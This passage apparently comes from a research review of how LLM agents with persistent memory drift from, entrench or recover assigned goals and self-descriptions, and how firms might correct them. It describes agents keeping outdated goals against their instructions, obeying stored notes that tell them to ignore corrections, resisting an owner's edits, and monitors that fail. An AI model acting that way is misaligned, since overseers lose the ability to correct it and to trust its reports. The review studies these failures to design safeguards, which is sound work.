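Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested goals under more direct pressure. They put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. Each stock served one goal at the expense of the other. The agents then received emails from dissatisfied investors and news of successful competitors. All of these messages favoured the goal the agents had not been given, but none contained an instruction to switch.

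The researchers measured drift by what the agents bought. If an agent left alone put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its goal, but only 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. After 30 quarters of trading, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37.

The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted furthest from the profit goal, so capability alone did not prevent drift. Drift nearly disappeared with a firmer prompt that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal.

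The agents may have moved more readily towards low emissions because the models already favoured them. Arike and colleagues also noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, the qualities developers train into assistants. Some of this drift may therefore have been a return to the models' defaults. But the messages for low emissions may instead have been more persuasive than those for profit, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

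Newer models held their goals much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All of these stayed at or very near zero drift over 30 steps. The prompt was even firmer than the one that had worked in 2025, but GPT-4o mini still drifted with it, so the wording doesn't account for the whole improvement.

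### Return to the model default

Assigned characters also tend to fade. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews the early evidence, including a 2024 study in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) extended the test to more than 100 rounds and also tested the same models with no assigned character, a comparison the desert study lacked.

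One study had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000. At ten points in each dialogue, it gave the model separate tests of its personality, its knowledge of the character and its willingness to answer harmful questions. As the dialogues went on, the models' personality scores moved away from the character's and towards the scores the same models got without a character. The models also refused more harmful requests, which again brought them closer to how they behaved without a character.

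The description of the character stayed in the input throughout, and the dialogues were well within the length the models could handle, but the description had less effect as they went on. The models lost the character faster when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe, than when they asked the character about itself. An agent that mostly does practical work may therefore drift faster than one that is mostly asked about itself.

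This is the clearest evidence of a return to the default, though it comes from conversations, not from agents with persistent memory. A vampire persona is also very different from a helpful assistant. A line such as "I value speed over caution" is a much smaller change and might last longer.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents persistent memory but no character or task. The prompt read, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each agent ran for ten cycles. At the end of each cycle it wrote a private note to itself, which it read at the start of the next. Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

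| Model | Built projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By chance alone, fewer than one model in ten would have produced the same pattern three times, but three of the six did. This suggests that agents without a self-description still have default behavior, which differs between models. However, Szeider set the models to vary their output very little, which makes repeated runs more alike, and the prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration". The same models might have behaved differently with another prompt.

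The agents also chose goals and kept them. One agent running o3 decided to build a store of knowledge, became interested in how ants find their way, and spent most of its ten cycles inventing and checking an algorithm based on ant navigation. The goal persisted, but nothing challenged it.

An agent running Gemini came closer to defending a self-view. It wrote a description of itself and tested it by predicting that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator. Instead, it began by rereading the description. It concluded that its prediction had failed but that the "meta-action was consistent with my nature". This resembles the misreading in Rabin and Schrag's model, because the agent took a failed prediction as support for its view of itself. However, this was only one run, and the agent did later make its predictions less specific.

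Models may also settle into characteristic behaviour when they talk to copies of themselves. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Conversations between copies of one model started out much like those of other models, then diverged from them. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku tended to draw its partner towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano readily shifted towards its partner's. The behaviour an agent drifts towards may therefore depend partly on which model it is talking to.

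Ko and Geiping support the claim of separate endings with a score that compares a model's distance from its nearest neighbour with the spread of its own endings. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the distance already includes the model's own spread, so the score is above 1 almost by definition. Two models with identical endings would score about 2, and four of the eight models scored lower. The researchers also repeated selected models' conversations, and those models ended up in similar places again, which is better evidence for the claim.

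### Shifts that are not gradual

Models don't always stay in even their default character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' internal activity when they answered as themselves with their activity when they played hundreds of other characters. This gave a scale of how much a model was acting as its usual assistant. The researchers then held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, without assigning the models a character. The models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of their own nature.

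The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on this scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The models mostly responded to what the user had just said, so a conversation that became steadily more emotional would look like drift. If the user changed the subject, the model might immediately return to its earlier position on the scale.

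Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found something similar in real work. They collected 57 long sessions of people using coding agents, the longest with thousands of steps. At various points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. A fresh assistant usually replies that it has no preferences, but partway through a session, many models named a language.

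Another model scored the replies from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant. Ding and colleagues compared each tested model's score with its score after an equal length of meaningless text. Of 23 models compared on one session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work. Among the newer models the researchers added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by less, and GPT-6 hardly at all.

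The size of the shift depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average shift of 0.165 points in Claude Sonnet 5, but five judges from different model families disagreed even about its direction. The shift was already present at the first measurement and then shrank slightly. It also persisted when the software condensed the session into a summary, which happened 169 times and changed the score by an average of only 0.03 points.

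The shift was not gradual, as drift would be. Text from unrelated sessions had much the same effect, so the agents were not building a new identity from their own history. A short reminder of how an assistant behaves restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested, which is also evidence against entrenchment. The shift looks more like a change of tone that sets in when a model has been working, and the models still gave their usual answers when asked what they were.

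### Old goals that outlast their instructions

The best evidence for something like entrenchment comes from experiments on what researchers call goal drift. In a second test, Arike and colleagues told agents managing a fund to minimise emissions in the long run but to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. The agents then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, sell the polluting stocks and return to their main goal.

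Most agents had trouble doing so, and they had more trouble the longer they had spent pursuing profits. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Agents failed to sell the wrong stocks they already had more often than they bought new ones.

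This is drift relative to the main goal, but the temporary goal persisted after the agents were told to drop it, which is closer to entrenchment. Agents that made this mistake were also more likely to describe the temporary goal as their own when asked.

Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying their own earlier behavior in the input. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift went away, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, the agents performed worse as the number of strings increased, apparently because they imitated them. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

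To test the idea, Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted from its profit goal. A newer model then took over with the whole record in its input. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown almost no drift on their own, continued to stray from the profit goal. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before answering usually recognised the right goal but often failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to it.

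A firm would create much the same situation if it moved its purchasing agent to a newer model but kept the old agent's records. In these experiments, the prompt stated the correct goal, but some models followed the record instead. Memory entrenched a practice rather than the self-description, which the practice contradicted. The same seems to have happened when Tallam restored an agent's original text.

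How often this would happen elsewhere is unclear. Menon and colleagues also simulated a hospital emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first while the administration pressed them to put the sickest first. Most models that inherited a drifted record there recovered, though Qwen3-235B was the main exception. Agents could fail in more ways in the investment task, including by just holding on to old stocks. In both settings the models saw the entire record for only ten more steps, while an agent with persistent memory might retrieve parts of it for months.

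### Lock-in as a claim about training

Amaral and Aschheim (2025), in *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, predict a more permanent kind of entrenchment. They suggest that as they approach human-level generality, AI systems will go from imitating any character on request to settling into a stable identity that resists outside influence, much as people do in adolescence. They think current models are still at the earlier stage.

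Their evidence concerns a model's parameters, not its memory. They trained four small models, with between one and eight billion parameters, to act as a "cautious scientist" and tested them repeatedly as training went on. Their main measure, refusal elasticity, is

1 − 2 × (average of |*p*ₛ − *p̄*|),

where *p*ₛ is the probability that the model refuses a request under a particular attempt to sway it, and *p̄* is the average over all the attempts. A score of one means that none of the attempts makes any difference. But a model that never refused anything would also score one, so a high score does not have to come from a firm identity.

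The results show little locking in. One model's score rose from about 47% to 64% within 20 training steps, then fell back towards its starting level. Another model's score rose from about 17% to over 80%, but the model's internal resemblance to the cautious scientist barely changed, and some of the rise may reflect a habit of adding disclaimers. The smallest model's score peaked, collapsed and partly recovered. The largest model's score rose and steadied, though Amaral and Aschheim measured it only five times.

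Even strong results of this kind would not show that an agent could lock in a goal by rereading its notes, because rereading does not change its parameters. If the hypothesis is right, it may even make that outcome less likely. A model with a more stable identity would be harder to turn into a frugal buyer or a hasty shop agent with a text file, and would return to its default sooner once the file stopped influencing it.

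## Correcting an agent whose memory supports its old self-description

An agent's parameters stay fixed while it works, so whatever it has come to treat as its character sits in stored text that someone can edit. The firm should therefore be able to correct the agent easily by restoring its original self-description. In the most direct test of this, Tallam changed an agent's self-description, let memories build up and then restored the original text.

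### The rollback experiment

The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Its first self-description contained instructions to be careful, ask clarifying questions and be open about what it did not know. Tallam replaced these with instructions to be concise and decisive and to leave out most caveats. Under the second description, the agent received a series of messages from users who wanted quick answers, and it decided which exchanges to store. Tallam then restored the first description and left the memories in place.

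In each condition the agent answered five workplace questions. One was about what to do with an odd-looking payment too small to trigger a manual check. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive trait | Favours immediate action | Thoroughness | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful text, no memories | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive text, no memories | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
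| Decisive text, with memories | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Careful text restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

On the first measure, the hysteresis ratio is (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0), or 0.68, so about two-thirds of the change remained after the text that caused it was gone. The same calculation gives 0.65 for favouring immediate action and 0.94 for thoroughness. The last column shows that the agent's answers no longer fitted its file well, although the file once again described a careful adviser.

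Tallam calls this a ratchet, meaning that a correction works less well the longer it is delayed, because the memory has absorbed more of the change. That is plausible, and the Pólya urn behaves similarly. But the experiment had only one delay, so it can't show that longer delays make corrections less effective.

The figure of 0.68 is also imprecise. If each score averages one answer to each of the five questions, changing one answer's score by a single point moves the ratio by 0.04. Under the decisive text, the agent scored at the top of the scale before it had any memories, so its score could not rise further. A scale with more room might have given a lower ratio. The judge also saw which self-description was in force, which may have made brisk answers seem brisker when the text asked for care. Both models came from OpenAI, and no human checked the scores.

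### What the memories contained

The larger problem is that the users had encouraged speed. One asked the agent to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness in the first response", and another message praised people who move quickly. An assistant that stores these requests and later gives short, firm answers is doing what its users asked, which doesn't require it to have any conception of itself.

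The restored text conflicted with these memories, so the experiment is some evidence that memory can outweigh a self-description. But the memories were specific requests, and most people would also follow those over general advice like the self-description. Nobody told the agent that the team had changed its mind about speed, and one sentence saying so might have been enough to correct it.

The experiment needed one more condition, in which an agent with the careful self-description received the same messages, chose what to store and then answered the same questions. A score of 5.4 on the decisive trait would mean that the period under the decisive text had no lasting effect, while a score of 2.0 would mean that this period explained the whole residue. If the agent scored 4.4, the users' preferences would account for 2.4 of the 3.4 points that remained, and only 1.0 point would come from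 the original agent having gathered its memories as a decisive adviser. Counting only that point would lower the ratio from 0.68 to 0.2.

The decisive text could have influenced which exchanges the agent stored and how it worded them. For example, a careful agent might have noted that the team likes quick answers "except about security", and that exception would have mattered for several of the five questions.

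### A second test with neutral memories

Tallam later ran a pilot without user preferences or a judge. It used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten security tasks and three runs of each. The memory was 50 short technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the tasks. Software measured how far each answer was from the one the careful agent had given with no memories. The hysteresis ratios, based on distance in meaning, were 0.78 and 0.80.

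These ratios are much weaker evidence than the first one, although they look like a replication. The measure records how far an answer moved but not in which direction, so an answer more cautious than the original would also count as residue. The notes were fixed in advance and the models retain nothing between calls, so the input after restoration was the careful text plus 50 notes, the same as if nobody had ever changed the self-description. The pilot therefore shows that irrelevant notes alter a model's answers, but it doesn't show that an earlier character persists in memory.

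The length of the answers supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at the start and 575 after restoration, perhaps because the model imitated the brevity of the notes.

Tallam accepts that the pilot cannot separate the residual effect of memory from the effect of adding any text. A planned study of 2,700 answers would add one condition with the memory cleared and another with filler of the same length. These conditions would help, but neither would test an agent that gathers the users' requests while running under the careful text.

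### False claims that survive the evidence

Mistakes about the outside world are easier to study, because the experimenter knows the truth. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that rewrites a summary of its progress after every action, using the previous summary and the latest observation. According to the summary at one point, the agent was in a bathroom and a metal pot held an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The new summary corrected the location but kept the false claim about the pot.

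The claim about the pot stayed in the summary through several more observations of an empty pot, then became vague and finally dropped out, without the agent ever recording that it was wrong. The location error came back after the agent had corrected it. A single check right after a correction could therefore miss an error that later returns, or suggest that a claim will persist when it later disappears. Choi and colleagues picked this episode after the fact, from one run of an agent built on a small model, so it illustrates what can happen but not how often.

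*Let It Go*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a broader failure called *narrative lock-in*. An agent arrives at a fluent, self-consistent explanation, treats it as established fact, and then uses it to interpret new evidence and decide what to do next. For example, if the shop agent decides that its hosting company caused the outage, it may read each new error message as further proof. If its software asks it to reflect, it may reflect on how to deal with the hosting company.

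According to the paper, user corrections, separate critic modules and reflection often fail to break the pattern, because they may inherit the same false premise. The experiments covered eight kinds of task and four models. The abstract calls the results preliminary and gives no rates, so it is unclear how often these methods fail.

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) tested how web-browsing agents respond to bad advice in memory. They gave the agents short notes written as lessons from experience, some helpful and others plausible but wrong for the task. On 77 web tasks, five models followed the wrong advice at the first step 63% to 72% of the time. Only 7% to 15% of the runs diverted by bad advice returned to the path the agent had taken without memory.

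The researchers had chosen those tasks because memory affected them, which probably inflated the effect, so they also built 231 new ones. On the new tasks, the wrong notes cut the success rate of Gemini 3 Flash from 33% to 7%, and that of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B from 11% to 1%. The more capable model was no better protected, since it had followed bad advice about as readily as the others on the first set of tasks, and its higher success rate had further to fall.

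In one group of tasks that comes close to entrenchment, the web page contained an explicit correction and the agent's memory contained a note to ignore it. The four models tested solved between 4% and 25% of these tasks without the note, and three of the four solved none with it. The low starting rates limit what this can show, and the notes were written as lists of things to do and not to do, so the agents may just have been following instructions. Still, a stored instruction to disregard corrections seems to work, which is a reason to worry about self-descriptions that, like the bold persona's, include a ready answer to warnings.

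### Errors about the self

The lines in an agent's self-description are harder to correct than a belief that one look can settle, and the reasons differ from line to line. "I have never caused an outage" is a factual claim that a server log could refute. "I work fast" is also factual, but the agent can make it true by reading it and acting on it. "I value speed over caution" is hardly a factual claim. If the firm decides that it now wants caution, no observation will show that the agent was mistaken. The agent has to accept that the firm may change its priorities.

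The failures in *KEEPER* and *The Compliance Trap* therefore only partly indicate what would happen with a self-description. They show that models can keep a false claim despite good evidence and can follow stored text when they shouldn't, but not that an agent defends claims about itself any harder than claims about pots. People seem to defend their self-views more strongly than their opinions of strangers, but nobody appears to have made the same comparison for agents.

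*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in a customised version of OpenClaw. The agent lost its Paul persona but still remembered having been Paul. In experiments that reconstructed this failure, the researchers waited until the agent's behaviour seemed to have recovered and then asked, "who am I talking to right now?" They classed 13 replies as Claude speaking for itself and not accepting Paul as its identity.

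In Tallam's experiment, memory preserved a way of answering after the text had changed. Here, the memory of having been a persona was not enough to keep the model identifying with it. The two studies differ too much for a firm conclusion, but together they suggest that stored experience may preserve habits better than it preserves an identity. If so, a firm that wants to correct an agent will have more trouble with its habits than with its identity.

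An agent's description of itself also depends on how someone asks for it. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, gave agents invented identities, each with a name, a mission and a "parent" identity it descended from. The agents could name the parent in all 48 cases when asked directly, but named it only once when asked to introduce themselves and say where they came from. A firm that checked a correction by asking the agent to describe itself could easily conclude that the correction had failed when it had succeeded, or the reverse.

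A persona can also narrow without anyone trying to correct it. In *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth*, Li (2026) had eight models generate 40 days of events in a character's life. On average, 95% to 98% of the actions over any five days repeated a category. Li calls this self-locking and attributes it partly to the influence of the character's accumulated history. This is persistence rather than entrenchment, since nothing challenged the routine. But a character that repeats itself also stops producing experiences that could change it. In a separate comparison, an adjusted system reduced the repetition of themes from 62% to 39%. Li withholds the details for commercial reasons, so other developers can't use the method or find out why it worked.

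### A fixed original and records the agent cannot rewrite

The simplest safeguard is to keep a copy of the original self-description that the agent cannot change. Ng and colleagues did this in their desert simulation and used the copy as a baseline for measuring drift. They did not compare agents with and without a fixed copy, so we don't know whether having one prevents any drift.

The rollback experiment suggests that such a copy would help only to a limited extent. After the original text was restored word for word, the answers stayed closer to the decisive style than to the careful one. Protecting the text stops the agent from rewriting its own instructions, but leaves in place any memories that contradict them. The agent is then much like someone who accepts a correction and goes home to a partner who still holds the old view of her.

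Protecting the records as well would address a different weakness. If the software logged every outage and skipped test, and the agent could not edit the log, the agent would receive signals that are hard to misread. In Rabin and Schrag's model, such signals keep a false belief from becoming permanent. None of these studies has tested this on an agent's view of itself. It also wouldn't have helped in Tallam's first experiment, because the users really had asked for speed, and locking an accurate memory of an outdated request only makes the request harder to remove.

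In that case it would help more to know where each memory came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, calls a stored item's source, time and chain of changes its *provenance*. The note "prefers speed" would then carry a label showing that one team had asked for speed in March, before the firm restored the careful text. Without such labels, an agent can come to treat a request or an opinion as a fact. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied personal agents that store a user's claim and can then read it back as trusted context in a later chat.

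A label helps only if it affects what the model does, and it may not. In *The Compliance Trap*, wrong advice did almost exactly the same damage whether it appeared among the developer's instructions or at the bottom of the page the agent was reading. If the source of a text affects models so little, the software may have to remove outdated notes before the model sees them.

### Teaching the agent to doubt its memory

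Chen and colleagues also tried warning the agent to verify a memory before acting on it. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, this made the agent less responsive to memory of every kind. The warning cut the damage from bad notes from 21 percentage points to 4, but it also cut the benefit of good notes from 31 points to 20.

Another approach was to let the agent attempt each task without memory and give it the notes only if it failed. With good notes, this raised the same model's success rate on the first set of tasks from 40% to 51%, while supplying the notes every time raised it only to 42%. On the newer tasks the two methods did about equally well. The researchers did not test this approach with bad notes, and it requires someone to know when the agent has failed.

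The idea is still useful for correcting a self-description. A firm could have its shop agent plan the next update twice, once with its memories and once without. If the agent plans to test the update only when it has no memories, then its memories are sustaining the old habit of skipping tests.

In *KEEPER*, Choi and colleagues trained one version of their agent so that small changes to the incoming summary would affect the next summary less, hoping that errors would die out sooner. Its task scores rose by one to three points, but the researchers did not measure whether it carried fewer false claims. They also warn that an agent can shed errors just by forgetting more, which loses true information too.

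### Review from outside

Reflection is a poor safeguard if the agent reflects from the same false premise. *Let It Go* therefore proposes Nexus, a system that separates doing the work from supervising it. The Observer logs what the agent did, and the WorldMap keeps a structured record of the situation, separate from the agent's own account. The Mentor compares the agent's claims with this evidence and intervenes when they don't match. Preliminary results suggest that Nexus shortens the time agents spend on a wrong path and helps them recover.

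On paper, this design has the right kind of independence, because the Mentor can consult a log that the agent's story has not influenced. But the case of the agents that graded their own work shows how easily that independence can fail, since a more capable grader tended to repeat their mistakes. Nexus also looks for claims that conflict with evidence, so it could catch a shop agent that falsely says it tested an update. It would be less useful with an agent that truthfully reports skipping the test because it values speed.

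To correct such an agent, a reviewer needs a standard of conduct. Tallam recommends recording how an agent behaves when the firm approves it, repeating the same tasks at intervals, and raising an alarm when its behavior has changed too much in total since approval. Reviewing edits one at a time could miss the combined effect of many small changes that each look reasonable. Tallam also argues that reviews should keep pace with the deepest layer that is changing. If an agent's memory changes daily, reviewing its self-description quarterly isn't enough.

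These proposals are sensible but untested, and they depend on a reliable judge. When Zhao and Zhao had two models grade the same 768 answers on a five-point scale, the models gave the same grade 48% of the time. On the main score, one model's grades averaged 12.5 points out of 100 lower than the other's, so a firm that switched judges could wrongly conclude that its agent had changed. The more lenient judge gave some credit to 28 of the 42 answers in which the agent failed to state the decision its identity required, while the stricter judge gave credit to none.

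### Restoring memory along with the text

If the model's parameters have not changed, restoring both the self-description and the whole memory gives the model exactly the input it had before. Its behaviour must then also return to what it was, apart from random variation, so the hysteresis ratio is zero by construction. No comparable remedy exists for people. A firm still has to determine whether it can find the right version and what it would lose by going back.

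In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's entire memory each time the agent writes to it. They had agents read a long series of conversations, asked them to return to an earlier point, and then tested them on what had been true at that point. On one benchmark, agents that were only told to go back, with their memory left unchanged, scored between 1 and 3 out of 100, depending on the model. Agents with the snapshot system scored between 31 and 39. Removing what an agent has since learned evidently works much better than telling the agent to disregard it.

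Even 39 is a low score, partly because the system had to work out which snapshot a request such as "undo the update about Paris" referred to. It chose the right one about 20% of the time on one benchmark and less than 40% on the other. An operator who knows the date of the change could avoid this problem by selecting the version directly. The tests used small models and concerned facts in conversations, so they do not show how well the method would work on an agent's character.

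Rolling an agent back to an earlier state can fail to correct it if the memories it keeps lead it to repeat the mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent to an earlier point in a task but lets it keep its reflections, so that it can learn from the failure. In one failed run, the system correctly returned the agent to a point before it had picked up a hand towel that blocked its progress. The agent then repeated the same actions because the reflections it had kept steered it away from the cloth it needed.

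The opposite choice can erase useful memories. *ChronoMem* deletes all later versions when it restores an earlier one. If the firm restored its shop agent's memory to last month's version, the agent would lose its hasty habits along with everything useful it had learned since, including the memory of the outage that showed why haste was a mistake. A snapshot wouldn't help if the agent had been hasty from the start, because there would be no careful version to restore. Restoring the memory also doesn't undo what the agent has done in the outside world. Its emails have already been sent, and it may soon read a reply that addresses it as the quick, decisive adviser it used to be.

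Zhao and Zhao come closest to testing this remedy on identity itself. They made an authorised, temporary change to each agent's identity, restored the original and then asked questions about it. The three models, all versions of GPT-5.6, scored between 70 and 89 out of 100 on these questions. Each scored higher than it did overall, so there is no sign that the temporary identity had much lasting effect. But each question opened a new conversation, and the agents had not spent weeks acting under the temporary identity. This suggests that a change is easy to undo before experience has built up around it, which is compatible with Tallam's result.

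### How stable should an agent be?

A firm wants its agent to accept correction but also to resist corruption, and if anyone can correct the agent, people with bad intentions can corrupt it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira et al. (2026) gave six agents persistent memory, email accounts and unrestricted command-line access, then let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Some researchers made ordinary requests and others tried to cause trouble. The study reports ten vulnerabilities and six instances of safe behaviour. Agents in that position are at risk if any visitor can change their self-description.

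*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) takes the argument for stability furthest. It notes that people can keep their identity after severe brain damage because no single part of the brain holds all of it, whereas an agent usually depends on one memory store. It proposes spreading an agent's identity over several "anchors", including its habits and relationships, so that the rest can survive if one fails. The paper argues that such agents would be more trustworthy as well as more capable.

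That may be so when the damage is accidental. But an agent with several anchors would also keep its character when its owner changed one of them on purpose, which is roughly what Tallam observed and regarded as a failure. Whether this counts as resilience or entrenchment depends on whether the original character was the right one. Developers can't be sure of that in advance, so they have a strong reason to prefer designs that an owner can still undo.

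Resisting manipulation and accepting correction conflict less if the agent can tell who is asking. Zhao and Zhao scored three models on resisting unauthorised changes to their identity and on following authorised ones. The model that resisted best, with scores of 66 and 70 on two sets of profiles, also followed authorised changes best, with 89 and 73. General stubbornness would have raised the first pair of scores and lowered the second. However, the test sent authorised changes as system messages and unauthorised ones as user messages, so the models could distinguish them by the label alone. They would presumably have followed a forged system message too. Even the best model was far from reliable at resisting unauthorised changes.

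For now it seems safer to protect an agent's self-description with software controls than to rely on the agent's own resistance to change. File permissions can stop a visitor from editing the self-description while still letting the owner edit it, whereas resistance based on memories of past successes would apply to both. Tallam similarly proposes that firms separate permission to change what an agent is from permission to act, and decide which kinds of internal change to allow and how fast.

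The owner may instead be the one making the mistake, perhaps by demanding speed in the week before a sale. An agent that resisted the change would be useful then, but it would also be a nuisance on many other occasions. A firm could get most of the benefit of such resistance by requiring a second person to approve any change to the self-description, or by delaying the change a day so that others have time to object.
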